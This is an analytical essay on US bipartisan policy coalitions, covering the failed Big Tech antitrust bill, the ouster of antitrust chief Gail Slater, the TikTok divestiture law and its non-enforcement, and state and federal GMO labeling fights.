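In 2019 a House subcommittee led by David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Over about 18 months it collected nearly 1.3 million documents and heard 38 witnesses, according to a speech by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, in the Congressional Record's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022). Its report found that the companies ran marketplaces their own competitors depended on, and used them to favor themselves. Google, for example, ranked its own content above other websites' even when theirs was better. The four companies had bought more than 500 others since 1998, and the antitrust agencies had blocked none of the purchases.

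Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in October 2021. It would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that use the platforms to reach customers. It would have stopped Google, for example, from putting its own reviews above others in search results, according to Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out*. The bill covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 business users, if the owner's American sales or its market value exceeded $550 billion.

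The Open App Markets Act would have let app makers on Apple's and Google's app stores use other payment systems, and let customers install apps from elsewhere. Klobuchar often brought up Spotify, which had to pay Apple 30 percent of its App Store revenue while competing with Apple's own music service.

The House Judiciary Committee had approved its version of the first bill in 2021 by only 24 to 20, with members of both parties on each side. All 11 Democrats on the Senate committee voted for both bills. Five of its 11 Republicans voted for the first: Grassley, Lindsey Graham, Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, according to CNBC's *Senate committee votes to advance major tech antitrust bill* (2022). Nine voted for the second, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had helped introduce it but opposed the first. Cruz had fought net neutrality, so support for antitrust action extended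 to Republicans who usually disliked regulating the internet.

Some of this support was soft. Cruz voted yes while voicing concerns about the bill, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents the large platforms, emphasized such doubts in *Majority of Senate Judiciary Committee Agrees* (2022), noting that some senators who voted yes wanted more work on the bill before it reached the floor.

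### Monopoly and censorship in one text

Democrats and Republicans gave different reasons for wanting the first bill. Klobuchar talked about monopolies that raise prices and squeeze small businesses. Many Republicans were angrier about platforms removing or restricting posts and users. Several platforms had suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, and conservatives argued that only enormous companies could silence people so effectively. When Grassley reintroduced the bill in 2026, he accused the companies of "censorship, favoritism or discrimination".

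One provision served both purposes: it would have barred platforms from applying their terms of service for businesses in a discriminatory way that materially harmed competition. Suppose an app store removes a small social network for failing to police threats but keeps a larger network with similar posts. A Democrat might see this as ordinary content moderation, while a Republican might see it as the discrimination the bill was meant to stop. A state attorney general could have sued, but would have had to prove harm to competition to win.

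In spring 2022, a group of internet law scholars, some of whom had received money from Google, warned that the bill could make it harder for platforms to remove misinformation and hate speech. Four Democratic senators then asked Klobuchar to change it. Her staff negotiated new language, but adding it would have cost Republican votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades*. The coalition had agreed on wording that each side could read in its own way, and the proposal to clarify it put that agreement at risk.

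This could lead to a dispute over the vote count. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the four Democrats insist on an exemption for content moderation and five Republicans refuse to accept one.

| Senators | Number | Vote on the bill without the exemption | Vote on the bill with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would support either version | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| Democrats who insist on the exemption | 4 | No | Yes |
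| Republicans who reject the exemption | 5 | Yes | No |
| Total in favor | | 59 | 58 |

All 63 senators could honestly tell the sponsors that they supported the bill in some form, but neither version would get 60 votes.

### Why the Senate never voted

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, repeatedly promised to bring the bill to the floor if it had the votes. In March 2022 his office told supporters to prove they had 60 votes. In July he said publicly that he supported the bills and told donors that the votes weren't there. In September a spokesperson said Schumer still planned to hold a vote (Edgerton and Birnbaum 2022, *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight*).

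Schumer may well have been right about the vote count. The *Washington Post* found fewer than 60 senators who publicly backed the bill, which had only 13 cosponsors. Grassley counted 20 Republican votes. With all 20, the bill would have needed only 40 of the 50 Democrats, but some Republicans withdrew, including Kennedy, who had voted for it in committee. He complained that Klobuchar treated anyone who asked a question as a servant of the industry. Other senators thought her unwilling to compromise, while her office said it had made more than 150 changes.

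Supporters told Axios that many senators were hiding their position until the vote to avoid pressure from the companies. This is plausible but impossible to check. It left the sponsors stuck, because Schumer wouldn't schedule a vote without commitments that these senators wouldn't make beforehand. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that a bill with enough votes would already be law, but the majority leader can keep such a bill off the floor.

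A crowded calendar helps explain why there was no vote that summer. Democrats were trying to pass a large budget bill, protect same-sex marriage and subsidize chip factories before the August recess. The calendar is a poor explanation for the lack of a vote in December, when Congress attached many unrelated measures to a spending package and could have attached these bills too.

The midterm elections were another reason for delay. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Mark Kelly of Arizona, both Democrats in close races, urged party leaders to wait until after the election. Both won in November, but the Senate still didn't vote.

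### What the companies' money did

Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between early 2021 and September 2022. That figure probably overstates what they spent on this bill, because lobbying reports give each company's total spending, not the amount spent on each bill. The lobbying did not stop the bill at first. The committee approved it in January 2022, even though, according to Klobuchar, the big technology companies had spent more than $70 million lobbying Congress in 2021.

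Advertising may have mattered more. The companies spent $130 million on ads, mostly in swing states, while smaller technology companies and consumer groups spent $2 million supporting the bills. Klobuchar said CCIA alone had spent $22 million on television in one week in May. The ads gave vulnerable Democrats a reason to want a delay, and the approaching elections made any delay more valuable to the companies.

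Lobbyists also warned each party about the harms it was most likely to believe in, which were lost privacy and harm to marginalized groups for Democrats, and threats to free speech and free markets for Republicans. The bills had backers with an economic interest, of the kind Yandle described, including Yelp, the search company DuckDuckGo and Rupert Murdoch's Fox and News Corp., which lobbied Republicans. None of them could match the spending of the bills' opponents.

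Some advocates also suspected Schumer's motives because his daughters worked for Amazon and Meta. There is no good evidence that this affected his decision, and he had an ordinary reason to avoid a vote, since it would have divided his party and might have failed.

The dispute over speech probably best explains the shortage of votes, since it lasted from spring until the end of the year and affected both parties. The companies had a strong incentive to encourage the dispute, though they didn't create it. Schumer, who controlled the floor, then spared senators from choosing by not calling a vote. Even a losing vote might have helped the coalition by showing its members who opposed them. The nuclear freeze's narrow defeat in 1982 had at least put House members on record before an election.

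### What passed, and who lost power

The December 2022 spending package included three narrower antitrust measures. They raised filing fees for large mergers, made it easier for state attorneys general to keep antitrust cases in their chosen courts, and required merging companies to disclose subsidies from certain foreign governments. The Los Angeles Times called the package Congress's first expansion of antitrust enforcement in decades, but none of the three measures restricted how a platform could treat its competitors.

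Republicans took over the House in January 2023. The new Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and the new chairman of the Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, had both opposed the antitrust bills. Ken Buck of Colorado, the bills' leading Republican supporter in the House, had been the senior Republican on the antitrust subcommittee and might have expected to chair it, but Jordan gave the post to Thomas Massie, who opposed the bills. Cicilline, the subcommittee's former Democratic chairman, left Congress in June 2023, and Buck resigned in March 2024.

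Democrats kept the Senate, but the Senate Judiciary Committee never took up the bill after Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced it in 2023, so the House alone can't explain why it stalled. Because the bill had no chance of passing the House, Senate Democrats had even less reason to reopen the argument about speech.

### Gail Slater at the Justice Department

An administration can enforce existing antitrust law without new legislation from Congress. In March 2025 the Senate voted 78 to 19 to confirm Gail Slater as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Slater had spent ten years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, and had advised JD Vance when he was a senator. She had admirers among both conservative populists and progressive critics of monopoly.

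One of the conservatives was Mike Davis, a Republican lawyer and activist who later joined Steve Bannon in opposing a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Davis had recommended Slater to Trump. His organization, the Article III Project, celebrated her confirmation in *A3P Statement on Gail Slater’s Confirmation to Lead Antitrust Division of DOJ*, calling her a "good friend" who would continue a "bipartisan antitrust renaissance".

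Their friendship broke down over a merger. In January 2025, before Slater took office, the department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying its rival Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. Davis praised the lawsuit, and HPE's legal team later hired him to help end it, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Good Riddance’* (2026). Slater doubted the company's arguments for a settlement. Davis and a colleague appealed to her superiors, who overruled her in June.

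The following month the department fired two of her deputies, Roger Alford and William Rinner. The official reason was reportedly insubordination. Ahmari (2025), a populist conservative, attributed the firings to their objections to private meetings between lobbyists and officials, and complained that the "wealthy and well-connected" were overrunning the reformers. Defenders of the settlement said it would create an American competitor to China's Huawei. Ahmari answered that HPE had not raised national security in its court filings.

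Officials overruled Slater again on the merger of the real estate companies Compass and Anywhere. She wanted an in-depth review, but Davis persuaded more senior officials to skip it, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg Government. The companies completed the deal in January 2026. Davis was also working for Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, which hoped to settle a lawsuit to break up the company.

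On February 12, 2026, the administration forced Slater out with Trump's approval. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) reports that Vance, her former boss, had stayed out of the dispute. The Senate had confirmed her with more votes than supporters of the antitrust bills ever claimed to have, but the president could remove her without its consent.

### Mike Davis's account

Davis wrote "Good riddance" when Slater left. He has admitted recommending her removal but says it did not help the companies he represents. He told his followers that Slater had damaged her own credibility with erratic decisions, and that his clients could therefore appeal them quickly and win. He expected her temporary replacement, Omeed Assefi, to be "much more aggressive" and harder to overrule, according to the Washington Examiner.

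Other evidence is less favorable to Davis. Slater's former deputy testified under oath that Davis had threatened in a call to destroy her job if she didn't approve the HPE settlement (The Washington Times, 2026). Davis denies making the call and says he pushed for the deputies' firing only because they had made false corruption allegations against him. The department says it decides such cases on their merits. Live Nation's shares rose on the day Slater left, which weakly suggests that investors expected the company, a client of Davis's, to benefit.

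People who were not her opponents' clients also criticized Slater's record. Some complained to the Washington Examiner that the division brought no new civil lawsuits against mergers or monopolies under her. It's hard to tell how much of this was her choice, since her superiors favored quick settlements and had reversed some of her decisions.

Davis's prediction about Assefi was barely tested. By April Assefi was considering a move to private practice, according to *DOJ Antitrust Chief Assefi and Dhillon, Department’s Civil Rights Head, Consider Leaving* (Samia, 2026). In late June Stanley Woodward, a senior official who had often clashed with Slater over settlements, took direct control of the division, as Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports.

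Davis still supported the Big Tech bill, which his organization endorsed again in June 2026. The bill was not aimed at HPE, Compass or Live Nation, so he could work for them and still demand limits on Google and Amazon. The coalition had agreed about platforms, but Slater's job covered the whole economy, and the progressives who admired her mostly wanted tougher enforcement against large companies in every industry.

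### Lawsuits that outlasted administrations

The government's lawsuits against the platforms have outlasted both the bills and Slater's tenure. Since 2020, the Trump and Biden administrations have each continued cases they inherited from the other.

| Case | Filed | Ruling on the law | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | 2020, under Trump | Illegal monopoly, 2024 | No breakup, 2025 |
| Meta | 2020, under Trump | Meta won, 2025 | None |
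| Google, advertising | 2023, under Biden | Illegal monopoly, 2025 | No breakup, 2026 |
| Amazon | 2023, under Biden | Trial still ahead | |
| Apple | 2024, under Biden | Trial still ahead | |

A lawsuit has an advantage over a bill because it continues unless someone drops it, while a bill that hasn't passed dies at the end of the two-year Congress and must be reintroduced. But the government still has to persuade a judge, and by September 2026 it had failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the two Google cases, the judges ordered changes to the company's conduct instead.

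The Trump administration was still pursuing Google in July 2026, when it asked an appeals court for tougher remedies in the search case, including limits on Google's payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). This weakens a Semafor column's claim that Trump's interest in antitrust was "always, and only" about online speech and faded when Meta and YouTube stopped policing political posts. The column acknowledged that the government was still seeking stiffer penalties against Google. Its argument better fits the mergers involving real estate brokers and network equipment, which the administration had less reason to care about because they had nothing to do with censorship.

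Both supporters and opponents of the bill now cite the court record. More than 30 groups opposed to the bill wrote to senators in June that the Google cases showed existing law could deal with antitrust problems. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) concludes that it could not, because judges found that Google had broken the law but left the company intact. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supports the bill. The government has shown that it can prove a violation in court, but a company may profit from the violation for years before a judge acts. Rules written in advance are partly an attempt to avoid that delay.

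### The bill returns in 2026

Grassley and Klobuchar introduced a revised bill on June 10, 2026. It applies to companies with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue whose platforms reach roughly a third of Americans over the age of 12. It still forbids these companies from enforcing their terms of service unfairly in ways that harm competition, but it also bars the government from dictating content outcomes. That addition addresses the Democrats' old worry, though only a vote will show whether it satisfies both parties.

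Organizations on the right and left still back the bill. They include Davis's Article III Project, the American Principles Project and Citizens for Renewing America on the right, and Public Citizen, Demand Progress and the Teamsters union on the left, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. Support in the Senate looks weaker than before. Twelve senators introduced the bill in 2021. Six did in 2026, and Grassley and Hawley were the only Republicans among those six.

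More recently, opponents have also argued that technology markets are open to newcomers. CCIA's *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026) cites as proof young AI companies that have overtaken established ones. This is decent evidence about the market for AI models but much weaker evidence about app stores, where an AI company still needs Apple's or Google's approval to reach most phones.

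If Congress doesn't act before January 2027, the bill will expire and its supporters will need new sponsors. Klobuchar won Minnesota's election for governor in November, CBS News reported, and is leaving the Senate. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat and another of the six, is retiring.

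## A law passed by both parties and put on hold by a president: TikTok

Unlike the Big Tech bills, which never got a floor vote, the TikTok law of 2024 passed both chambers by more than four to one. President Joe Biden signed it, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. Donald Trump then declined to enforce it for a year while his administration arranged a sale that may not satisfy the law.

TikTok is a video app with about 170 million American users. Its parent company, ByteDance, operates in China, where the law requires companies to help with intelligence work and give the government access to their data. Supporters of the 2024 U.S. law feared that China could collect information about Americans and secretly adjust the algorithm that picks the videos they see.

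These supporters ranged from Nancy Pelosi to Jim Jordan and included most of the center of both parties, so they were not a left-right coalition. The left-right alliance in this case opposed the law and lost the vote. Even a majority this broad couldn't get its law enforced, so a narrower coalition should not assume that it could.

### What the law required

The law barred American app stores and web-hosting companies from distributing, updating or hosting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The prohibition took effect on January 19, 2025, 270 days after Biden signed the law. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a sale counted only if the president determined that it would end Chinese control and rule out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

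The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was a path to a sale, evidence of significant progress toward it, and binding agreements to complete it.

A company that broke the law faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for every American who used or updated TikTok as a result. An app store that served 10 million of TikTok's users could owe $50 billion. But only the attorney general, whom the president appoints and can fire, could seek these penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The law did not let states, competitors or private citizens seek them.

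### How a foreign aid package carried it through

The House passed the bill on March 13, 2024, by 352 to 65. Republicans voted 197 to 15 in favor and Democrats 155 to 50 (JURIST, *House of Representatives approves bill to ban TikTok in US*, 2024). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who voted no, complained that the bill had gone from committee to the floor in four days.

The Denver Gazette's *House votes to force sale of TikTok by Chinese owner* (2024) called the opponents an "unusual alliance" of the House's left and right edges, the same word Husseini had found in decades of such reports. The two edges cooperated in the debate. Thomas Massie, who controlled the opponents' time, gave some of it to two California Democrats and to Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right Republican from Georgia. But the 65 opponents also included mainstream Democrats, such as Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence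 Committee.

Many of the opponents' arguments were about presidential power. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), Massie warned that presidents would abuse their discretion to decide which apps were under foreign control, and said the bill should at least have a sunset date. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, one of the two Democrats, feared that a future president would use it "to profit and silence". Greene asked who was going to buy the app. The opponents were right to worry about the president's discretion, but they expected presidents to enforce the law too eagerly, not to put it on hold.

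The bill then stalled in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, was holding it up. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Marco Rubio, its senior Republican, had endorsed the bill at once, but it was unclear whether it had 60 votes, according to Good Morning America's *House passes bill that would ban TikTok*.

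In April, Speaker Mike Johnson added a revised version of the bill to a $95 billion aid package, mainly for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The revision gave ByteDance nine months to sell instead of six, with a possible three more, and Cantwell endorsed it. West Hawaii Today's *Legislation that could force a TikTok ban revived* reports that House leaders were also looking for votes for the aid, so each measure may have helped the other. On April 20, the House passed the part of the package with the TikTok measure by 360 to 58. Three days later, the Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18. According to CNN's *How each US senator voted on the $95 billion foreign aid package* (2024), 31 of the 46 Republicans who voted supported it, as did all but three of the Democrats and independents.

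Sponsors of the Big Tech bills had similarly hoped to attach them to the December 2022 spending package. Because the TikTok law passed in a later package with aid to Israel, nobody can tell from the Senate vote how many senators wanted the law. Rubio, who had endorsed it, voted against the package. Bernie Sanders also voted no, because of the aid to Israel. In the House, Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, voted against security measures she supported because the TikTok provision came with them. She said in *Congresswoman Hoyle's Statement Following Voting in Opposition to Bill* (2024) that a member cannot "cherry-pick" parts of a bill on final passage.

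### Trump's reversal and the five orders

Trump had been the first president to move against TikTok. In August 2020 he used emergency economic powers to ban transactions with ByteDance, and days later he ordered it to sell its American TikTok business. Federal courts blocked the ban because it exceeded his authority. The lawsuit over the sale order was on hold from February 2021 while the Biden administration negotiated with ByteDance, but the talks failed.

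On March 11, 2024, two days before the House vote, Trump said on television that a ban would help Facebook grow. He was about to become the Republican nominee, but 93 percent of the House Republicans who voted supported the bill anyway (AllSides, *Republicans Deal Blow to Donald Trump in TikTok Fight*, 2024). After winning the election, he asked the Supreme Court to delay the law so he could find a political solution.

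The Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that the law targeted China's access to data, not what people said on TikTok. It stressed that the ruling was narrow. Biden had already said he would leave enforcement to Trump, who would take office a day after the deadline (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*).

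TikTok shut itself down for American users on the evening of January 18 and began restoring service the next day. Trump signed the first of five orders pausing enforcement before Apple and Google returned the app to their stores in February.

| Order signed | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
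| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

### The legal argument for not enforcing the law

In his first order, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days and to tell the companies in writing that they had not violated it and faced no liability. He did not rely on the 90-day extension or claim any progress toward a sale, as the Congressional Research Service noted two days later.

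The ordinary justification for not enforcing the law is that prosecutors can't pursue every violation, and courts give the executive branch wide freedom to choose its cases. The Justice Department made a much more ambitious argument in letters to Apple, Google and other companies, which became public in July 2025. It argued that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. Attorney General Pam Bondi had concluded that the law should not be read to infringe on those powers. The department also gave up its claims against the companies.

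Choosing which cases to bring is different from suspending a whole law for every company it covers. The law capped the delay a president could grant at 90 days, which would have run out on April 19, 2025, nine months before the sale closed. The Supreme Court had ruled only on free speech, so it had not rejected Bondi's constitutional argument, but that argument would also let presidents set aside many other laws that touch on foreign policy.

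It is hard to get a judge to decide the question, because only someone the orders harmed could sue. TikTok, its users and the app stores benefited from them. A competitor such as Meta might have claimed an injury, but the same administration was suing Meta for monopolization at the time.

The companies still took a risk. The government had told the Supreme Court that it could bring a case up to five years after a violation, so a later attorney general could try to collect penalties after Trump's term ends. The companies would then have to rely on Bondi's letters.

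### Who owns TikTok now, and who runs the algorithm

The sale closed on January 22, 2026. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app's data protection, content moderation and algorithm security. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX own 15 percent each. Other new investors own 5 percent, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own 30.1 percent, and ByteDance owns 19.9 percent, according to Outlook Business.

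Under the law, a company is foreign-controlled if owners based in China or another listed adversary together hold at least 20 percent of it. ByteDance's stake falls just short of that, so the total would reach 20 percent if a Chinese investor among the affiliates held another tenth of a percentage point. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) describes only some of those affiliates as American firms.

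The algorithm is a bigger difficulty, because the joint venture licenses it from ByteDance. The law rules out "any" cooperation in operating the algorithm, and a license usually creates continuing obligations on both sides. ByteDance also kept advertising and online shopping, which have to work with the app every day. Defenders of the deal can say that the new company retrains the algorithm on American data and Oracle guards it, so Americans use a separate copy that Beijing can't adjust. They can add that the law doesn't require anyone to buy the algorithm. The critics seem to have the better reading of the text, though much depends on the terms of the license.

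The law's text may not matter, because the president decides whether a sale qualifies. Trump determined in his order of September 25, 2025, that the planned sale did. Any challenge to that determination had to be filed within 90 days, a period that ended about a month before the sale closed.

The dispute returned in July 2026 over a separate law that bans TikTok on government devices. Government lawyers concluded that officials could use the app again because ByteDance no longer owned it. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objected that ByteDance still had its 19.9 percent stake, and that Americans were using the same app that politicians had called a security nightmare. The article's writer has long considered the campaign against TikTok a moral panic, but both points are correct.

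### What voters thought of a ban

The Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans whether the government should ban TikTok.

| Survey | All adults in favor | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| Fall 2023 | 38% | 50% | 29% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 39% | 30% |

The 2025 results come from Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025). The Sun Journal, NewsNation's *Support for TikTok ban declining among US adults* and All Global News' *TikTok Ban Losing Support* reported the earlier figures.

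About half of the Republican decline came before Trump changed his position, so he can't have caused all of it. The second half looks more like the effect of a party cue, since Republican support dropped another 11 points after the fall of 2023 while Democratic support barely moved. The share of Republicans who called TikTok a major security threat also fell, from 41 percent in May 2023 to 25 percent in early 2025, while the Democratic share stayed near one in five. Other events could have contributed, including the passage of the law itself, which made a ban less hypothetical.

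Whatever caused support for a ban to fall, the parties did not polarize. The gap in support between them shrank from 17 points to 9 because Trump was moving his supporters toward the Democrats' view. Many people in both parties just stopped supporting a ban, and a third of adults were unsure.

Pew asked about a ban, though, and the law's sponsors had always insisted they wanted a sale. Some people who opposed a ban in 2025 would probably have supported a sale.

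### Why Congress objected so little

A few supporters of the law objected. On the day it took effect, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts said there was no legal basis for extending the deadline. But Congress let each successive order stand. Its members have rarely explained their silence, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

Several of the law's leading supporters had left Congress. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who sponsored the House bill, resigned in April 2024, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who managed the debate for its supporters, retired at the end of that year. Rubio became Trump's secretary of state.

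Trump was also much harder for the remaining Republicans to defy than he had been in March 2024. He was now president and could sign or veto their bills, and he had a following among their primary voters. Opposing him would have meant attacking their party's leader to defend a policy that most Republican voters no longer supported.

That doesn't explain why Democrats, who usually had no trouble accusing Trump of ignoring the law, were reluctant to do so here. Accusing him was awkward because Biden had also let the deadline pass and a quarter of House Democrats had voted against the bill. Demanding enforcement in 2025 would also have meant asking the government to take away an app whose users opposed a ban by a wide margin, with only 12 percent in favor.

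Supporters in both parties had also told voters that the bill was not a ban. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, its Democratic sponsor, said in the debate that he wanted TikTok to keep operating without Chinese control. Anyone who took that position could accept each delay as more time to find a buyer. By the time the terms of the sale were clear, most people thought the dispute was over, and objecting to the algorithm license meant reopening it.

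### Did the law work anyway?

The House vote of March 2024 and the Senate vote that April were both large enough to override a veto, so Trump probably could not have stopped the law with one. But he could stop its enforcement by signing an order, and the coalition failed to get the law enforced for at least a year. To reverse him, Congress would have needed to pass another law over his objection and then rely on his attorney general to carry it out.

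Defenders can reply that the law still changed who owns TikTok. In 2020 Trump tried to force a sale without a new law and failed, and Biden's officials negotiated for two years without result. With the law in place, ByteDance gave up about four fifths of the American joint venture. Each order delaying enforcement had an expiry date and might not be renewed, so the companies still risked enormous penalties. TikTok shut down for one night and the app stores stayed cautious for weeks, which suggests that the companies took that risk seriously.

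The reply is fairly convincing about ownership but much weaker about control of the algorithm, which several sponsors had treated as essential. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, told the House that the bill would separate TikTok's data, algorithms and source code from ByteDance. Two years later ByteDance was still licensing the algorithm to its successor. The law gave the president the leverage to get a deal, and he decided which of the law's conditions the deal had to meet.

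Congress might have protected more of what it voted for by letting state attorneys general sue the app stores. Trump's orders would not have bound state officials, and one state willing to sue might have been enough to enforce the deadline. But this would also have exposed Apple and Google to dozens of possible plaintiffs, giving them a stronger reason to fight the bill.

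## A weaker federal law that replaced a stronger state one: GMO labeling

The TikTok law gave states no role. In the dispute over genetically modified food, a law in one small state got national companies to change their labels, but Congress then took away every state's power to require such labels.

Genetically modified organisms (GMOs) are plants, animals or microbes whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. About three quarters of foods sold in the United States contain ingredients from them, mostly corn and soybeans, according to *Labeling Genetically-Engineered Foods* (Craig, 2017). The Food and Drug Administration considers these foods generally as nutritious as others and has never required a general label for them. Campaigners wanted one so that shoppers could decide for themselves. Opponents said a label would suggest a danger that scientists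 had not found.

### Voters who agreed in polls and divided at the ballot

| Poll | Democrats for mandatory labels | Republicans for mandatory labels |
|---|---|---|
| AP-GfK, December 2014 | 71% | 64% |
| Mellman Group, November 2015 | 92% | 84% |

The first poll comes from PBS's *Poll finds Americans support GMO food labeling* and the second from the Center for Food Safety's *U.S. Polls on GE Food Labeling*. Advocacy groups paid for the second poll, according to Consumerist's *Poll* (2015). In the AP-GfK poll, 24 percent were neutral, which probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. Even so, more than six in ten conservative Republicans in the AP-GfK poll wanted labels, and only 7 percent of all adults opposed them.

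Many of these opinions were probably weak. In a 2016 survey, 58 percent of adults said they had only a fair or poor understanding of GMOs, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Support GMO Food Labels But Don’t Know Much About Safety of GM Foods*.

Supporters of the two parties divided over Proposition 37, a labeling law that Californians voted on in November 2012. Bovay and Alston (2016), in *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, compared results from more than 16,000 precincts and found that support for Democrats and Barack Obama was the main predictor of a Yes vote. In their corrected figures (*Correction*, 2017), each additional percentage point for Obama went with about half a point more for labels, so a precinct where he won 80 percent would give labels about 20 points more than an otherwise similar one where he won 40 percent. They projected that only Hawaii,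 Rhode Island, Vermont and the District of Columbia would have passed the measure. Precinct results can't show how any individual voted, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the seven points in the AP-GfK poll.

The economist Jayson Lusk offers an explanation in *Support for GMO Labeling a Left-Wing Phenomenon?*: people on the left and right differ little about whether GMOs are safe to eat, but those on the left are more willing to regulate. A poll question about labels doesn't mention regulators or lawsuits, both of which were part of the ballot measure.

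### Who ran the campaigns

| | California, 2012 | Washington, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for labels | 48.6% | 48.9% |
| Money for labels | $8.9 million | $8.4 million |
| Money against labels | $45.6 million | $22.0 million |

California's labeling campaign brought together organic food companies, Consumers Union, the United Farm Workers and the California Council of Churches, according to Food Safety News' *GM Food Labeling in California Goes Down in Defeat* (2012). The state's Democratic and Green parties endorsed it. The seed and pesticide company Monsanto gave $8.1 million to the No campaign, nearly as much as the Yes campaign had in total.

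Washington's campaign looked more like a left-right coalition because a Democratic state senator, Maralyn Chase, and a Republican state representative, Cary Condotta, led it. A former chairman of the state Republican Party supported it too. But Ballotpedia's *Washington Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Measure, Initiative 522 (2013)* lists only one other sitting Republican official in favor, along with dozens of Democrats and about a dozen local Democratic clubs. The state Republican Party opposed the measure. There was broad agreement among voters, but the organizations that campaigned for labeling came mostly from the left and the organic food business.

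Support for California's labeling measure fell from 61 percent in a September poll to 39 percent in one taken in late October, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*. A business group sponsored the later poll, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the measure lost. The opponents' advertising surely helped, and the measure was easy to attack. It would have let people sue grocers without proving any harm, and it would have required labels on soy milk but not on milk from cows that ate modified corn. Several newspapers endorsed labeling in principle but told readers to vote no.

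Food companies also worried about what shoppers would think of them. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, their main trade group, collected money for the Washington State campaign in an account that hid which companies had contributed. An executive told colleagues that the account would "shield individual companies from public disclosure and possible criticism". The association later paid $9 million and apologized to the state's voters, according to *Campaign finance penalty believed to be largest in U.S. history*, from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

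### How Vermont changed the bargaining

Connecticut passed a labeling law in 2013 and Maine in 2014, but neither would take effect until enough other states had acted. Connecticut's law required four states, including a neighbor. Vermont's Act 120 had no such condition. The legislature passed it in April 2014, by 28 to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House (Gillam 2014, *Vermont lawmakers send GMO food-labeling law to governor*). Many of those who voted no agreed that shoppers had a right to know but feared that food companies would sue, according to Vermont Public's *GMO Labeling Bill to Become Law* (2014). The legislature also expected a lawsuit and set up a fund to pay for the state's defense.

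The companies sued within months. In April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend the law and dismissed most of the companies' claims that federal rules overrode it. The judge let their free speech claims go to trial, but thought those claims were more likely to defeat Vermont's ban on calling modified food "natural" than its labeling requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws*.

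Vermont's Act 120 took effect on July 1, 2016, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each product. To avoid the fines, a food company could label its products only in Vermont, a state of about 625,000 people, use the same label everywhere, or stop selling in the state. In January 2016 Campbell Soup announced that it would label its products nationwide, and General Mills, ConAgra and others soon followed.

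The industry had sought a federal law since before this labeling began. In July 2015 the House passed a bill to keep labels voluntary and override state laws. It won the votes of 230 of the 242 Republicans who voted and 45 of the 183 Democrats. Critics called it the DARK Act, for "Denying Americans the Right-to-Know". A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, when only 48 senators voted to end debate.

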